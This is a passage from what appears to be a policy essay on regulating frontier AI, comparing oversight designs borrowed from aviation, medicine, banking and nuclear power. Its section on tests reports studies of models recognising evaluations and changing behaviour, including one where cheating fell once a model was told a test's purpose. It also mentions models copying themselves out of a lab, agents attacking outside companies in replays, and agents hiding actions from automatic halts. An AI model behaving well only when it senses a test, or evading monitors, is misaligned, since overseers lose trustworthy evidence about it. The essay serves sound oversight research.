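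Under Kolt's five principles of preparedness, regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied portfolio of strategies, choose strategies that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting with new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. The strategies should be "uncorrelated", meaning that a mistake in one is unlikely to affect the others. Engineers avoid safeguards with a shared cause of failure for the same reason.

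American AI law does badly on this test because the three state laws share their main definitions and therefore their gaps. The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with a single set of federal rules. Its definition of an incident is better because it covers loss of control even when nobody is hurt. But the bill has no clause restoring the state laws if a court strikes down the federal duties, so one judgment could leave the whole country with no reporting rules. A court might avoid that result, but adding a one-sentence clause to restore the state laws would remove the risk.

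States learn almost nothing by copying one another's laws word for word, but varying the laws makes more work for companies, and one that operates in three states would rather fill in one form than three. Legislators could use the same form in every state and vary something else, such as who investigates or how audits work. After a few years they would have some evidence about which arrangement finds more problems.

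### Objections to flexible rules

**Uncertainty for companies.** A developer planning a data centre for 2029 can't be sure which rules will apply if officials can change a threshold in 90 days. This objection is strongest for expensive duties, such as audits or limits on training, and weak for reporting, where a change may only add a page to a form. Signposts help because companies can watch them too. Fixed laws aren't completely predictable either, since legislatures tend to rewrite them in a hurry after an accident.

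**Changing too soon.** Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work and late ones leave people unprotected. Flexible powers help officials correct early mistakes, but agencies often find it easier to add a requirement than to admit that an old one was useless. This is a good reason to let duties end automatically when nobody uses the results.

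Revising the rules creates a risk of regulatory capture, because each revision gives companies another chance to influence them and few others take part when the changes are technical. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that policy should develop "openly and repeatedly", with governments strengthening rules as capabilities evolve. The company may be sincere and is probably right, but this approach would also suit a company with a large policy staff better than a charity with two people who follow the subject. Regulators could publish the evidence behind each revision and pay outside experts to argue against the change, although neither step would give other groups as much influence as the companies.

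Officials who can tighten a rule can often loosen it too, and the pressure to loosen is greatest when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised the asset threshold at which American banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had grown to about $210 billion in assets when it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter rules had contributed to weak supervision of the bank.

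Legislators could make it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. Officials might be allowed to tighten a requirement immediately, but the change would lapse after six months unless the legislature confirmed it. Before loosening a requirement, they would have to publish their evidence and give others time to challenge it. Rules written in panic just after an accident would then expire by default, and a year without accidents would not be enough to justify removing a good rule.

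## Where methods from other sectors fit AI poorly

Regulators developed drug trials, safety cases, capital rules and accident investigations for industries very different from AI, and each method relies on features of its original industry. Carpenter and Ezell make this argument about drug approval. Across these methods, six conditions matter most: a clearly defined product, failure rates known from experience, a hazard that does not change in response to testing, slow change, damage that people can contain and learn from, and a regulator that can check a company's claims.

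Critics often reject comparisons with older industries because AI is software, develops quickly and belongs mostly to private companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and finds that many acknowledge these differences. It still defends the comparison, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. A difference can rule out one design and barely affect another, so it makes more sense to test each condition a design depends on than to accept or reject a whole sector.

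### A product with clear edges

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because everything software can harm is outside the software itself. A frontier model, by contrast, is sold for general use. The same model can answer homework questions in a chat window or, given a command line and the right passwords, run a company's servers.

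A changing product also makes evidence hard to combine. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because every patient took the same molecule. If 1,000 businesses each connect a model to different tools, their records cover 1,000 slightly different systems, and a failure in one might not occur in the others.

Approval before release fits AI worst, since a customer can change the approved product the next day. A partial answer from aviation is to approve a whole setup with stated limits of use, as a safety case can, so that officials would not need to understand everything inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "viability domains", ranges of operation within which a system stays safe. Operators can monitor a reactor core, for example, with a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow. An AI rule could similarly limit how many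 agents run, which networks they can reach and how much money they can spend, whatever model is inside. This approach works for systems that a developer runs itself, but not for a model that anyone can download and modify.

It can also be hard to tell what counts as a failure. Hatz cites a study, drawing on other high-risk industries, that advises AI developers to decide beforehand which types of event to report. This advice suits nuclear reactors, where engineers have agreed terms for most mishaps, but for AI it could recreate the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is.

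### Failure rates learned from experience

If a system has a probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

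| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | About 3 million |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion |

Trials meant to confirm a low failure rate must be independent and resemble real use, and any failures raise the number of trials needed. Confirming that a system with a true failure rate of one in two million stays below one in a million takes about 7.7 million trials, according to a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). At a rate of one in a million, a service that handled a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times daily, which may be too often.

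*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds that current sets of test prompts are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose experts think two rates are equally likely for a certain harmful answer: once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If 520 prompts don't produce that answer, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%.

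Numerical limits are therefore the hardest rules to apply to AI, especially aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bank capital requirements that depend on estimated risk are hard to apply for the same reason.

Nuclear engineers once lacked accident data too. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor ran. Confirming that with 95% confidence would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, and American power reactors had run for only a few hundred. The study instead combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. An AI model has no parts whose failure rates can be measured separately like this, but the equipment around it does. Officials could demand a tested failure rate for a shutdown switch even if nobody can supply one for the model.

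*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability for an AI system and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then check the system from outside. The tool makes many small changes to an input and records how close each one comes to causing an error. It then fits a bell curve to the results and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of error. This can estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate is reliable only if the rare cases follow the curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that rare cases don't always do so, for example when a language model reads text with random typing errors. Their method also leaves out deliberate attacks. It suits the automatic braking system in their case study much better than an agent that chooses its own actions.

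Kaur suggests running better tests instead of more of them. If a team of skilled testers could make a dangerous model misbehave 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time, a single failed attempt by the team would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the earlier example. However, these percentages are illustrative, and nobody can know how often a team would trigger a kind of failure that no one has seen.

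### A hazard that does not react to tests

A steel beam behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but a frontier model may not. Developers publish a "system card" describing the tests they ran on each new model, and recent cards report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The card gave little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour.

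*Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake.

Two recent experiments suggest that a model's behaviour in a test depends heavily on what it thinks the test is about. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was told that a task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable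 real use, whereas most people worry about the opposite. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially.

These findings are compatible, because peralice's sentence also told the model what the test measured. In both cases, the failure rate in tests is a poor guide to the failure rate in use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the model recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and they support a claim that the rate is below one in ten.

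This weakens any safety case that relies mainly on tests of a model's behaviour, and running more tests may not help. Kaur points out that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers it is being tested, the results together can't reveal more than that strategy does.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had discovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU now requires road tests as well as laboratory ones. AI developers can likewise compare test results with records from real use, and Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track this gap. A law could require every large developer to publish it. But the comparison is possible only once people are using the model, so it can't protect the first users. Blocking the model's network connection gives better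 protection until then, because the block works whether or not the model recognises a test.

### Slow change

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

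The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If progress has doubled in speed, regulatory delays matter twice as much. California's proposed fix to its incident definition may take effect almost 18 months after the breach, and in that time models would advance about as far as they used to in three years. A yearly audit would have to cover as much change as two years used to bring. Yearly audits and detailed technical standards are affected most, and it may not be obvious when a standard is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder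 to measure.

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission capped the size of new reactors at 3,800 megawatts of heat, partly to let experience catch up as designs quickly grew larger. A cap on AI development would serve the same purpose, but officials would find it harder to choose what to measure.

Airlines inspect many aircraft parts after a set number of flights or flying hours, so busy aircraft get more frequent checks. An AI law could similarly require a new audit whenever a developer's best model improves by an agreed amount, instead of on fixed dates. Faster progress would then bring more audits without a change in the law. Auditors would have more work, and Kolt and colleagues think automated oversight may become necessary where people can't keep up. Automation would help with the workload but could introduce a common-cause failure if the auditing software has the same blind spots as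 the models it checks.

### Damage that people can contain and learn from

A crash usually destroys one aircraft, and regulators can ground the others while investigators look for the cause, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy. Kolt and colleagues warn that a minor defect in a widely used model can spread to all the applications built on it, and that an attack that works on one model may work on others with a similar design.

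Accident investigation is especially hard to apply to AI because it helps only if people can still apply the lessons after the accident. Mengesha argues that learning by doing is undesirable, or even infeasible, for AI regulators because harms are becoming more severe and leave less time to respond, whereas regulators in other fields built up trust and experience over decades. Kolt and colleagues add that intervention can become less useful as evidence accumulates. In a pandemic, for example, a lockdown works best before the virus has spread widely, when officials know least about it.

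Investigators can replay software more easily than a physical accident. After the TWA explosion in 1996, they could not repeat the explosion on the same aircraft to find the source of the spark. If an AI developer has saved the model and its records, investigators can restart an agent just before it did something unexpected, change one detail and run it 1,000 times. Suppose the agent attacks an outside company in 200 of 1,000 runs when it can use a message board, and in ten of 1,000 when it can't. The message board would be a very likely cause. The developer could also take just hours to change every copy it runs, while airlines may need years to modify a fleet.

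Replays are possible only if the developer kept the exact model and tools, and even then the websites an agent visited may have changed. Some of the July records contained false entries. An agent might also recognise a replay as a test.

Replays are still a good reason to take small incidents seriously. According to several works in Hatz's review, AI lacks the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Nobody should want AI policy to gain that sense through a comparable catastrophe, so regulators need to learn as much as possible from failures like those of 2026.

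### A regulator that can check the company's claims

US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and regulators see hundreds or thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. Nobody in government sees an AI developer in comparable detail.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can achieve without legal powers. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the size and wording of a survey it relied on. METR also reviewed parts of another report, published in August, and its access varied widely from part to part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this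 review, though it made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reviewers would have found that conclusion much harder to reach from the report alone.

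The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about the pace of research, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR has also acknowledged that the practices behind its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

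Safety cases also fit AI poorly because the company both writes the argument and holds the evidence. Any risk score that a developer calculates for itself has the same problem.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes close supervision more practical. If five developers each had 100 resident examiners, the government would need 500 people, less than 1% of the number who examine banks. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may depend on an industry having a manageable number of firms, and they note that computing providers can often detect large training runs. Hatz describes a similar argument from arms control, that inspectors who can't verify software may be able to verify chips. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does little once a model's weights are public. If training became cheaper, more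 companies could also build capable models, and regulators would find it harder to watch them all.

Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell offer some reassurance from the history of medicine, noting that European drug regulation was once laxer than America's but moved towards the stricter American standard.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "holds" means frontier AI meets the condition well enough for the design to work, or the design barely depends on that condition. Designs that assume a failure, or respond to something an agent has done, generally do better than those that rely on predicting a model's behaviour.

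| Design | Clear edges | Known failure rates | Hazard does not react to tests | Slow change | Containable damage | Checkable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad incident reporting | Partly holds: companies may describe the same failure differently | Holds: a report needs no failure rate | Holds: reports can come from real use | Partly holds: reports may concern models already replaced | Partly holds: near misses help, but a first catastrophe may come without one | Partly holds: companies control the records |
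| Buffers based on estimated risk | Fails: a new tool can change the risk overnight | Fails: there is too little data to set the buffer | Fails: a model may behave better while someone scores it | Fails: estimates soon go out of date | Partly holds: money can repair financial losses but not deaths | Partly holds: auditors can check funds more easily than scores |
| Removing a safeguard on paper | Partly holds: internal tests have clear limits, customers' systems often don't | Holds: the method assumes the failure | Partly holds: network limits are unaffected, but AI monitors may not be | Partly holds: developers must repeat it after major changes | Partly holds: it can limit agents' reach but can't recall stolen weights | Partly holds: outsiders can test the controls if they have access |
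| Safety case | Partly holds: it can cover one named setup | Partly holds: developers can measure safeguards better than models | Fails: much of the evidence comes from tests of behaviour | Partly holds: each new model may need a new case | Partly holds: small failures can correct the argument | Partly holds: reviewers depend on the company's data |
| Approval before release | Fails: customers change the product afterwards | Fails: rare harms require too many trials | Fails: good results may not carry over to real use | Partly holds: the company must wait, but reviews may lag | Partly holds: it can stop a release but not an internal accident | Partly holds: there are few companies, but much of their testing is private |
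| Automatic halt | Holds: the trigger is a specific event | Holds: it needs no estimate of how often the event occurs | Partly holds: an agent may hide what it is doing | Partly holds: officials must update the trigger | Partly holds: it can stop a long attack but not an instant leak | Holds: officials can run unannounced drills |
| Accident investigation | Holds: investigators study one event | Holds: one accident is enough | Partly holds: an agent may act differently in a replay | Fails: findings that take years arrive too late | Partly holds: it works for small failures but may be too late for a catastrophe | Partly holds: detailed records exist, but access is mostly voluntary |
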